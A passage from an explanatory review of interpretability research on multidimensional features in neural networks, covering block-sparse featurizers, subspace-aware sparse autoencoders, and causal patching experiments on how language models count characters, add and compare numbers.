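| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by principal components | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping a plain SAE's features therefore removes most of the BSF's advantage on independent features. Grouping works less well when concepts tend to occur together, because features of different concepts are then active at the same time.

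The BSF still split some shapes between two blocks. It split different shapes in different training runs, and each shape had a single block in at least one of the ten runs. Changing the number of blocks didn't stop the splitting, and when the BSF could keep eight blocks instead of four, it split every shape. The two blocks usually held nearly orthogonal parts of the shape, whereas SAE features cover different regions of it. Someone who looked at only one block could therefore mistake a three-dimensional shape for a flatter one.

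Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule that selects blocks in order of decreasing norm, skipping any that overlap too much with one already chosen. In the example above, this rule would skip C, accept B and rebuild h exactly. On the correlated data, it raised the proportion of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

They had less success with blocks of different sizes. In the ordinary BSF, up to three one-dimensional features could end up in one block, so they tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks. None of the four selection rules they tested put features in blocks of the right size. Correct matching would have lowered the loss, but moving a feature between blocks first raises it, so training got stuck. For now, the researcher has to choose the block size in advance.

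### Counting the dimensions of visual concepts

Fel and colleagues judged BSFs trained on DINOv3, a vision model, by estimating how many bits it would take to transmit an activation with 20 per cent error. The total includes the bits needed to list the active blocks, give their coordinates and correct for what they miss, plus a share of the bits needed for the dictionary. They used this measure because nobody knows the true features of a real network, and because reconstruction improved with every increase in block size and so would have favoured the largest blocks.

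Listing which blocks are active takes fewer bits when the blocks are larger. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 81 bits, while naming 24 separate directions out of 12,288 takes about 247. But each block also needs bits for every coordinate it contains, so blocks that are too large use more bits than they save. In the version with orthonormal blocks, the shortest descriptions came from blocks of two to four dimensions, rather than single directions, at every dictionary size. In the version with a free encoder and decoder, the best size was between one and three dimensions. According to the paper, the direction of the effect is more reliable than any particular block size.

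This measure penalizes flexibility, so it is better evidence than reconstruction alone. But it describes the dictionary as a whole, and a block may not use all of its dimensions. To measure how many a block uses, Fel and colleagues computed its stable rank. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a block's coordinates, centred on zero, this is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest axis. If the variances along four axes are 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. A line has a stable rank of 1, and an evenly filled circle has a stable rank of 2.

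The mean stable rank in DINOv3 levelled off at about three, between two and four, even when each block had 16 dimensions. The effective rank gives more weight to weak axes and would be about 3.4 in the four-axis example. In the same study, it was around ten for 16-dimensional blocks in two of the three BSFs. So a few axes dominated, but the blocks also used many weaker ones.

Neither measure can distinguish a block that holds one three-dimensional concept from a block that holds three one-dimensional concepts, which Jerpelea and Ananthram observed. Ruling this out requires looking inside individual blocks. The clearest case comes from InceptionV1, an older vision model with separate neurons for curves at different angles. Fel and colleagues found one block that was active for all these angles. As a curve rotated, 59 per cent of the block's variance lay in a component that went round a circle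 once. Another 18 and 12 per cent lay in components that went round two and three times, compared with 0.04 per cent each in a control with matched noise. In this case, the separate neurons and SAE features seem to be fragments of one continuous variable.

The figure of two to four dimensions does not carry over to language. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that the figure may reflect the three-dimensional scenes in the images. The original paper also suggests that block sparsity would probably be the wrong assumption for language.

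### Why single directions can split a subspace

Nobody seems to have published a test of these featurizers on a text-only language model, but *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026), also first posted in June, describes a closely related method called SASA. It also keeps the groups of directions with the largest norms, and it adds a penalty that shrinks unneeded dimensions in each group.

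They first prove that an SAE may need a very large number of features to represent one multidimensional concept. Suppose it can use only one feature, with a positive or negative value, for each point on a circle of radius 1. Each feature then represents points along one line through the circle's center. With N evenly spaced lines, a point can be up to 90/N degrees from the nearest line, which gives a maximum error of sin(90°/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 requires 16 features, and keeping it below 0.01 requires 158. If two features can be active together, two are enough to represent every point.

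More generally, if a concept spans d dimensions and at most k features can represent it at a time, with k smaller than d, the number of features needed for a relative error of ε grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d − k)/k). The proof assumes that the concept's values fill a continuous patch of directions in the subspace, so the bound doesn't apply to seven fixed points for the weekdays, which seven features can represent exactly.

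A second theorem is that adding a direction within a concept's subspace lowers the average loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, even if the dictionary already contains an orthonormal basis for that subspace. This generalises the earlier example in which seven weekday features had a lower penalty than four. The theorem assumes that values are spread evenly over a sphere, and it doesn't cover TopK SAEs. Under the same assumption, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for SASA puts the whole concept in one group. They prove this for one concept at a time, so the result may not hold when several are present, as in real activations.

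A synthetic test with four concepts present at a time supports the first theorem. When a TopK SAE could have 64 features active at once, it used about 32 for each 16-dimensional concept, probably one for each direction and sign. When it could have only 32 active, it spread each of these concepts over about 650 different features and explained 47 per cent of the concept's variance. SASA explained 83 per cent with the same number of active coordinates. The SAE used about eight features for each four-dimensional concept under both limits, so this severe splitting appears only when the SAE can activate few features relative to the concept's dimension.

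### Groups of directions in GPT-2 and Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi then trained SASA and three kinds of SAE on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained each on 300 million tokens, with 24,576 directions and a target of 120 active coordinates per token. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six and kept 20 groups per token. The first row of the table shows how well the model predicts text from the rebuilt activations, on a scale from 0 (activations replaced by zeros) to 100 (original activations).

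| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions preserved | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| Absorption, concept families | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Descriptions predict activity | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption is the problem described earlier, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one activates in its place. SASA had less absorption, but its reconstructions were slightly worse and its groups were harder to describe in words.

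For concept families such as weekdays, months, countries and colours, SASA had the lowest absorption in all nine combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. For first letters, TopK or BatchTopK SAEs sometimes did better. This is roughly what we would expect if "starts with S" needs one direction and the day of the week needs several. However, the family test compares a whole SASA group with single SAE features, and a group is less likely to miss examples of a concept. With groups of two instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4 per cent, close to the Matryoshka result.

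Another test measured whether the units that detect a family also reveal which member is present. A classifier given at most six coordinates identified the right member 86.2 per cent of the time with SASA and 68.9 per cent with the best SAE. But the test considered only units that were active on at least half of a family's examples. If an SAE had a perfect feature for each weekday and the days were about equally common, the test would exclude all seven features. The result therefore shows that SASA keeps a family and its members in one unit, but it can't show that the SAE failed to distinguish the members.

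Some of the groups have an internal order. In Mistral 7B, the average positions of the twelve months within one group formed a ring in calendar order. A group in GPT-2 was active on days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. This looks like a broad concept, time, that contains narrower ones, but a group with spare dimensions could also hold several separate concepts.

Different groups, by contrast, were nearly orthogonal. For the 500 most active groups in a smaller GPT-2 dictionary, Dalili and Mahdavi measured the largest cosine between any direction in one group and any direction in another. The median across pairs was 0.13, about the same as for random subspaces of this size. The structure is thus mostly within groups, and the groups relate to each other in a way that is close to the one-hot picture.

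On prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", the researchers also removed the part of Mistral's activation at "Monday" that lay in the weekday group's eight-dimensional subspace. The total probability of weekday names as the next word fell from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent. For months, the corresponding total fell from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Removing random subspaces had no effect, so the model uses information in the weekday and month subspaces. But any weekday name adds to the total, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the order of the days.

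The remaining probability also suggests that the groups don't contain all of the model's information about the concept. Naowarat and colleagues found a related problem in HuBERT, a speech model. They compared several methods for finding the subspace that holds a speaker's identity, and none found a subspace that properly contained it for new speakers.

### Dividing the whole space at once

BSFs and SASA choose a few subspaces for each token from a large set. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) instead divides the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces that apply to every token. Huang and Hahn think of each subspace as a variable, such as "previous token", that always has exactly one value. Since two values of the same variable never occur together, a model can store them close together in one subspace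 with little interference, while independent variables need orthogonal subspaces.

The first test of this idea used the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. The network placed the two groups in orthogonal subspaces and packed the features of each group together.

Huang and Hahn look for subspaces in a trained model by rotating its activation space and dividing the rotated coordinates into groups. They train the rotation to make each activation's nearest neighbour as close as possible within every group. If a group holds one variable, the points cluster around that variable's values, so close neighbours are common. If it mixes parts of two variables, each combination of their values lands in a different place, so neighbours are further apart. The method also merges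 groups that still share too much information.

Five tests in GPT-2 small were based on parts of the model whose workings earlier researchers had identified. Each test concerned one piece of information, such as the previous token, a person's name or the last two digits of a year. It replaced one subspace's activation with its value from a different text, measured the change in the output, and repeated this for every subspace. A Gini coefficient summarised how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if all subspaces had equal effects to nearly 1 if a single one was responsible.

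Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two divisions by principal components and 0.21 for a random rotation. However, they report scores for the settings that did best on these same tests. Without adjusting for the size or variance of the subspaces, the SAE clusters did better than their method in two of the five tests.

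The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on texts stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When prompted to complete the sentence again, the model gave the text's answer about 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gave the true one, physics. The researchers then replaced the activation in one 256-dimensional subspace with the activation from a prompt with an invented person, for whom the model had no facts to recall. After this change, the model always gave the text's answer. Replacing the activation in the same subspace to disrupt the model's use of the text had no effect. A separate 64-dimensional subspace mattered for copying from the text but not for recalling facts. The researchers found subspaces with similarly separate effects in Gemma 2 2B.

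These results are good causal evidence that different kinds of information can occupy separate subspaces in a language model. They provide little evidence about how many dimensions a single concept occupies, because the method starts with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions. A subspace that large could contain a circle representing the days of the week, hundreds of nearly orthogonal directions, or both.

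### Subspaces that don't pass through the origin

Another approach starts from a known concept with several values, such as the day of the week, and looks for the subspace that holds it. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses affine subspaces, which are ordinary subspaces shifted away from the origin. A point in one has the form

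b + y₁v₁ + y₂v₂ + …,

where b is a fixed offset and the y's give the position. For example, the earlier vectors mammal = 3a + 2m, bird = 3a + 2b and fish = 3a + 2f span three dimensions, but all three lie in one shifted plane. The offset carries what the categories share, and the position in the plane distinguishes them.

The method can steer a model by sampling different points from the subspace, which produces varied outputs that still relate to the concept. Steering along a single direction can only strengthen or weaken the same effect.

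*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, tested such methods on four language models, including Gemma 3 1B. Methods that used several dimensions consistently scored higher than those that used one. Prompting scored lower than the best of these methods on the smallest models but higher than all of them on the larger ones.

The advantage of several dimensions over one is consistent with the one-hot picture, because seven orthogonal weekday vectors don't lie on one line, and an affine subspace needs six dimensions to contain them all. It would be more informative if two dimensions did as well as six. *MAxBench* provides some evidence of this, since the scores of affine methods changed little with more dimensions, though they rose slightly for some concepts.

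### Better units or just more flexible ones

Whether blocks appear to fit better than directions depends on what the comparison holds fixed. With the same number of active units, a block is more flexible because it can use several numbers where an SAE feature uses one. But the SAE is more flexible if the number of active coordinates is the same, since it can choose any 120 directions, whereas SASA has to take them in groups of six. In that case, the SAE could never fit worse if both methods allowed negative values and training were perfect.

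*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) trained BSFs on MolmoAct2, a robot model that turns images and written instructions into movements. MolmoAct2 is the closest model to a language model that BSFs have been trained on. With 16-dimensional blocks, the mean stable rank was about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3.

The researchers also tried to make the robot reach for a different object while editing as few features as possible. Each block had three dimensions. The table gives the average number of features edited and the effect of these edits as a share of the effect of replacing the activations themselves.

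| Edited activations | BSF blocks (coordinates) | Effect | SAE features | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object's name | 2.2 (6.5) | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| Image | 20.4 (61) | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| Target's position | 1 (3) | 99.7% | 1 | 98% |

The BSF needed fewer units for the first two edits, but the SAE needed fewer coordinates for all three. The SAE's edits also worked better for the image. So these results don't establish that blocks are the model's own units.

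The GPT-2 experiments allow a stricter comparison, with 12,288 directions in each dictionary. SASA preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's predictions using 30 pairs of directions per token, while a TopK SAE preserved 98.7 per cent using 30 single directions. If most concepts in that layer occupied planes, we would expect the pairs to be well ahead, since they carry twice as many numbers. Part of the shortfall may come from training, because SASA has an extra penalty and half as many units to choose from. Still, these results give no reason to think most of what GPT-2 stores in this layer is multidimensional. The better evidence for subspaces in language models comes from particular concepts, such as the ring of months in Mistral.

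## Causal experiments on how models use numbers

Most of the measurements so far describe where activations lie. Experiments on numbers have tested more directly how later layers use those positions, because every calculation has a known answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to rotate curved representations of numbers to calculate how much space is left on a line of text. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares two numbers largely along straight lines, even though its representations of numbers also lie on a curve.

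### Patching and ablation

Ablation deletes part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average, to test whether the model gets worse at a task. Patching runs the model on two prompts and copies part of an activation from one run (the source) into the other. If P projects onto the chosen subspace, the patched activation is

h′ = h + P(h_source − h).

For example, if h = (3, 5, 1) and the source is (7, 2, 4), patching the first axis gives (7, 5, 1). If the output changes as expected from the source prompt, the subspace contains enough information to control the answer. This doesn't show that the model needs the subspace, because the same information may be stored elsewhere too.

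*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that a patch can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 on one prompt and 1 on another, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate affects the output but is 0 on both prompts. Patching from the second prompt into the first along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes because the patch changes the second coordinate, which the model never uses to tell these prompts apart. This is a particular risk when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect.

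### Counting characters to the end of a line

Much of the text that language models learn from, such as source code and archived emails, has lines of limited width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where these lines break. In one of their prompts, lines can be up to 50 characters wide, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

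The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. Haiku receives tokens rather than characters, and the text doesn't state the line width, so the model has to track the number of characters since the last break, the width of earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word.

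The average activations for the 150 possible character counts form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of the variance among them. A linear probe could still predict the count almost perfectly from activations after the model's second layer (R² = 0.985), so the probe's accuracy does not show that the count has a single direction.

Ablating the main dimensions of this curve in one early layer made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also edited activations in the "aluminum" prompt at the last two tokens in three early layers, subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one. Editing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

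These experiments show that the subspace holds the count the model uses. But they would have worked with any arrangement that gave each count its own position, so they provide little evidence about the shape of the actual arrangement.

### Why the curve ripples

Representing the 150 counts as orthogonal directions would make them easy to distinguish, but would take up 150 dimensions. A line needs only one dimension, but either neighbouring counts are hard to distinguish or the vector for 150 has to be far longer than the vector for 1. A curve in a few dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors have similar lengths.

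Suppose that, ideally, each count would be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. Squeezing this pattern into a few dimensions produces ripples. To make this easier to analyse, the researchers put the counts on a circle, which gives the table of similarities the same wave-shaped eigenvectors as the table for the months. If each count is similar only to its closest neighbours, the pattern contains slow and fast waves in almost equal amounts. Keeping the constant part and the two slowest waves takes five dimensions and leaves a cosine of about

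(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

between two counts separated by an angle θ. This is 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, −0.25 at about 104°, 0 again at 144° and 0.2 at 180°. Distant counts should be orthogonal, but their cosines instead swing between negative and positive values.

The cosines between Haiku's average activations alternate in the same way. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point was attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into a rippled curve. Crowding is therefore enough to produce ripples, but the simulation doesn't show that it caused them in Haiku. Karkada and colleagues derived similar ripples from the statistics of text.

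### Rotating one curve against another

At each line break, Haiku stores the width of the line that just ended as a point on a second curve. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then compare the two curves. A head computes one vector from the current token and another from each earlier token. It copies information mainly from the earlier tokens whose vectors have the largest dot product with the current token's vector.

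Suppose a count of i lies on a circle at an angle of i degrees, and a width of k at k degrees. If the head rotates the count by 8 degrees, its dot product with the width is cos(i + 8 − k). This is largest when k − i = 8, so the head responds most strongly when eight characters are left, whatever the width. If the count and the width were instead positions along a straight line, their dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing as the count rises and has no peak near the end of the line of text.

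Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of rotation in the model's weights. They trained a probe for every count and every width, passed the probes' vectors through the weights of an attention head, and compared the results. The head aligned each count with a slightly larger width. They made the same comparison without a head and with a random head from the same layer. The rotation is better evidence than the patching experiments that the shape matters, because the weights perform an operation that would not work on a line.

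One head can't separate all the values, since its output with 5 characters left can be similar to its output with 17 left. Haiku has several such heads with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve, mostly in two dimensions, on which all the values are well separated.

In the final step, late in the model, the number of characters left on the line, r, and the length of the next word, w, occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces. If each is plotted on its own axis, the straight line r = w separates words that fit from words that don't. The researchers fitted a flat boundary of this kind to average activations and used it to predict line breaks in individual cases. It scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

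The researchers also tested their account by changing only the text. In files that record changes to code, some of the heads involved in counting attend to the marker "@@" instead of the previous line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, the model originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Inserting "@@" without changing the length of the line drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted this prediction. The researchers tried 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction mostly came from code. Sequences that drew more attention away from the line break also tended to change the prediction more.

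### Ten features or one curve

The researchers first looked for the mechanism with one-dimensional probes but made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features responded to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. At most counts, two were active. Activations rebuilt from just these ten features followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

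Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the features and the curve are two descriptions of one object. A list of how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature accurately describes a head's behaviour, and so does a single rotation. The list is much longer, and the researchers call this extra length a "complexity tax".

The ten features tile the curve, in the sense used earlier for SAEs. Dictionaries of different sizes divided it in much the same way, although some features also depended on the width of the line. But Bhalla and colleagues found that different types of SAE divided the weekdays differently, so the type of dictionary may matter more than its size.

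### Adding numbers on several dials

Adding two numbers requires their exact last digits as well as their rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that models represent a number a on a generalised helix, which combines the number itself with

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair of waves acts like a dial that turns once every T numbers. On the dial with period 10, each step is 36°, so 37 is at 252°, the same position as 7. On the dial with period 100, each step is 3.6°, so 37 is at 133.2°. Adding 25 turns the first dial half a circle to 72°, the position for 2, and the second a quarter of a circle to 223.2°, the position for 62.

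"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and analysed GPT-J in the most detail. It fitted a helix to the activations at the first number, patched the fitted vector for that number into a prompt with a different first number, and measured how much the model's score for the original answer rose. The table compares the helix with the whole activation, the first nine principal components, and a nine-term polynomial.

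| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86 per cent of the effect of the whole activation, while the polynomial recovered 37 per cent. The helix also did better than the nine principal components, even though they preserve as much variance as any nine dimensions can. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect. Removing the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

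For division by five, the polynomial and the helix both recover 83 per cent. This makes sense if the model mainly needs the rough size of the number. The principal components beat the helix on three of the six tasks, so the activations also contain useful information that the helix does not capture.

The remainder task shows a weakness in the measure. A nine-term polynomial scores nearly as high as the whole activation, even though it is far too smooth to separate odd from even numbers up to 99. Because the measure uses only the score of the right answer, it can also rise when a patch makes both answers more likely.

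In GPT-J, attention heads carry the helices for a and b to the last token. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, then build a helix for a + b and turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these layers use identities such as the one given earlier for cos(a + b), but they could not isolate this step. So there is good evidence that GPT-J uses the periodic parts of its number representations to add, but weaker evidence that it adds by rotating them.

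Other models seem to rely on these waves less. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 4 12B for a 22-dimensional subspace that controls its answers to sums. The 11 directions that best matched the waves recovered only 23 per cent of the subspace's effect. The corresponding figure was 84 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, which also seems to use ordinary addition for weekdays and months.

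Finding the waves in a model doesn't show that the model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found them in the number embeddings of many kinds of model, including classical word embeddings, but only some of these models cleanly separate numbers by their remainders. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that waves with period 10 were readable in every model it tested. Rotating them changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, no more often than rotating a random plane did, and the new answer never matched the rotation.

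### Comparing numbers along a line

A model can find the larger of two numbers without circular features, as long as larger numbers are further along a line. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. Its activations for numbers lie on a curve, but changing them along a single direction was usually enough to reverse the comparison.

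If the source prompt in this task contains 99 and 61, and the patched prompt contains 12 and 61, a successful patch makes the model answer 12, not 99. The patch makes the model treat the first number as the larger one, and the model then takes that number from the patched prompt. The table shows how often this happened in 400 test cases, counting only answers in which the whole number was right.

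| Patched part | First number differs | Second number differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One direction at the first number, layer 13 | 94% | not tested |
| One direction at the second number, layer 13 | 0% | 78.5% |
| Plane for both numbers, layer 14 | 81% | 94% |
| Whole activation at the second number, layer 14 | 82.5% | 11.5% |
| One direction for the result, layer 15 | 100% | 65% |

The plane arises because a single attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. If the numbers are y₁ and y₂, the relevant part of the activation becomes

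v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where f₁ and f₂ increase with the numbers. The directions v₁ and v₂ are almost orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.08, and a straight boundary in their plane separates the two possible answers. When the researchers moved activations around the plane, the model's answers changed roughly along this boundary.

The researchers identified twelve neurons that contribute to the calculation, which is not a simple subtraction. Six in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of numbers or compare numbers within those ranges, and six in layer 15 combine the results into a general comparison. Freezing all twelve greatly reduced the effect of patching the plane.

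Patching the whole activation often failed when the second number differed between prompts, because it also carried over the last digit of the source's second number. In one case, the source contained 71 and 89 and the other prompt contained 71 and 52, so a successful patch should produce 52. Patching the single direction produced 52, but patching the whole activation produced 59. Across the test cases, patching the whole layer-14 activation produced the right first digit 98.5 per cent of the time. The single direction therefore carries the size that matters for the comparison, while other parts of the activation carry at least the last digit.

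The researchers found the direction at the first number by searching for the largest effect, a method that could produce the illusion described earlier. With 16 training examples, the search found a direction that worked on all of them but on only 69 per cent of new ones. They therefore used 128 examples, and a second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction (cosine 0.99). This concern applies less to the direction at the second number, because it is the direction in which the activations vary most.

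Hindupur and colleagues claim that these directions are enough to change the answer, not that the model needs them, so the curved part could still contribute to the comparison. They also found a similar mechanism for three numbers, but many of those patches shifted the model's scores without changing its answer.

Models seem to compare quantities with units differently from plain numbers. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, and tried to predict the models' preferences from various properties of the quantities. For metric lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the lengths on a common scale explained at most 4 per cent of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences. Two facts, which quantity had the larger numeral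 and which had the larger unit, together explained 76 per cent. Causal interventions on these two differences also shifted the answers more than interventions on the alternatives. So a model that represents plain numbers along a line doesn't necessarily represent all lengths along one.

### Order on a line, identity in the rest

If a model needs only a line to compare numbers, the other dimensions of a number's representation may serve another purpose. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, tested this in a model that is small enough to analyse mathematically but isn't a language model. It reads 100 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, outputs the largest so far. Its single attention layer scores numbers i and j in proportion to the dot product of their learned vectors, Eᵢ·Eⱼ.

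The model has to select the largest number and then name it. To select it, the model must give larger numbers higher attention scores. For a given margin between successive scores, the shortest vectors all lie on one ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. But the model's output layer can't distinguish numbers on a single ray. If the vector for 3 is a multiple of the vector for 1, its output scores are the same multiple of the scores for 1, so the same answer scores highest for both. Naming the numbers therefore takes at least one more dimension.

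This argument would also work if the numbers lay on a straight line that misses the origin, with number i at (aᵢ, 1). Output vectors (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²) would then give scores of aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)², which are highest when j = i. The trained model nevertheless learned a curve. The curve's longest dimension accounts for 70 per cent of the variance and puts the numbers in almost perfect order.

The researchers patched this dimension and the remaining ones separately. Suppose the sequence begins 1, 300, 120, 450, and the patch into the vector for 300 comes from the vector for 700. If this dimension carries order, patching it alone should make the model keep answering 300 after 450 appears. If the remaining dimensions carry identity, patching them alone should make the model answer 700 until 450 appears, and then 450.

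| Patched part | Order follows the source | Identity follows the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 40% | under 1% |
| Remaining dimensions | under 3% | 92% |
| Whole vector | nearly always | nearly always |

The two parts clearly have different effects, but 40 per cent is far from complete control. Many of the failures occurred when the source was only slightly larger than the competing number. In those cases, the patched number usually got the highest attention score, but the model still spread its attention over other numbers. In a second experiment, which used a different kind of sequence, patching the line made the altered number win the comparison in 87 per cent of cases.

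Patches along random directions transferred neither order nor identity. This control is weaker than it sounds because those patches averaged 1.1 in size, compared with 12.5 for patches along the line.

A linear probe also predicted the numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.981), but its direction had a cosine of only 0.22 with the line that controls comparison. An accurate probe can therefore point in a very different direction from the one the model uses.

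The line depends on how the model compares numbers. When the researchers based the attention scores on the distance between vectors instead of their dot product, no dominant ordered direction appeared. When they changed the output layer so that it could in principle name numbers on a ray, both the line and the curve remained, so the need to name numbers doesn't fully explain the curve.

### One number, several uses

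The line-break and comparison studies have more similar findings than their titles suggest. Haiku needs a rotation to detect that about eight characters are left, because the dot product of positions on two straight lines has no peak at a fixed difference. Determining whether the next word fits only requires comparing two quantities, and Haiku does this with nearly orthogonal subspaces and a flat boundary, much as Qwen does to identify the larger of two numbers.

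Different layers can also use different parts of one activation. Suppose a model stores a number as both a position on a line and a position on a dial with period 10. A layer that uses the line can compare 37 with 90, but a little noise would make 37 hard to distinguish from 38. A layer that uses the dial can easily distinguish 37 from 38, but not from 97. The results for GPT-J fit this description, since the periodic parts mattered much more for addition than for division by five.

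The experiments on Gemma 4 give more direct evidence from a language model. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues divided their 22-dimensional subspace into 9 directions that the output layer uses to choose a digit and 13 that it can't use. When they swapped only those 13 directions between two numbers with the same first digit, the first digit stayed the same, but the next digit changed to match the other number in 77.6 per cent of cases. Some directions therefore affect the current digit and others affect the next one. The researchers found the same pattern in a second model, Ministral 3 14B.

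The directions also depend on whether the model receives the problem as text or as an image. When Gemma solved the same kind of sum in both formats, using the subspace from one format in the other recovered only 53 per cent of the effect. Rotating and rescaling the changes raised this to 91 per cent. The numbers kept roughly the same arrangement in both formats, but along different directions.

None of these studies patched the line and the dials separately in a single language model on both comparison and addition. The order and identity study comes closest, but its model learned only one task. Qwen and GPT-J may therefore differ partly because they are different models, not only because the tasks differ.

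If the one-hot picture were right and each number had its own orthogonal direction, the variance among equally common numbers would be spread equally across those directions. But in Haiku, six dimensions hold nearly all the variance among 150 counts, and in Qwen, the direction that controls the second number has the most variance. A direction that puts numbers in order would not by itself be evidence against the one-hot picture, because a linear projection can put even orthogonal vectors in order, as with the months earlier. Orthogonality appears instead between different quantities, such as Qwen's first and second numbers, or the space left on Haiku's line and the length of the next word.

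## Steering and projection experiments

Other experiments cover a wider range of concepts, including dates, letters, ages and probability distributions. In some, researchers steered the model by moving an activation along a path, then observed how its predictions changed. In others, they removed part of an activation and checked what information they could still read from the rest.

### Straight lines and curves

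Steering usually moves an activation in a straight line. On the way from h₀ to h₁, it passes through the points

(1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁, with t going from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model stores a concept on a circle of radius 1, with one value at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1), 90 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so it lies off the circle. Manifold steering instead averages the two angles, which gives a midpoint at 45 degrees, or (0.71, 0.71), on the circle.

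The mismatch grows with the distance between the values. The arc is 1.11 times as long as the straight line for the two points above, and 1.57 times as long for opposite points. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of ratio in language models and found that it varied considerably between concepts. Their nonlinear steering method outperformed a linear one by the most where the ratio was high.

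However, a straight path that leaves the circle can still pass the values in order. On a circle of the seven days of the week, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the midpoint between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, but its angle is still halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If later layers scored each day by a dot product with its point on the circle, Tuesday and then Wednesday would still score highest along the straight path, though by small margins.

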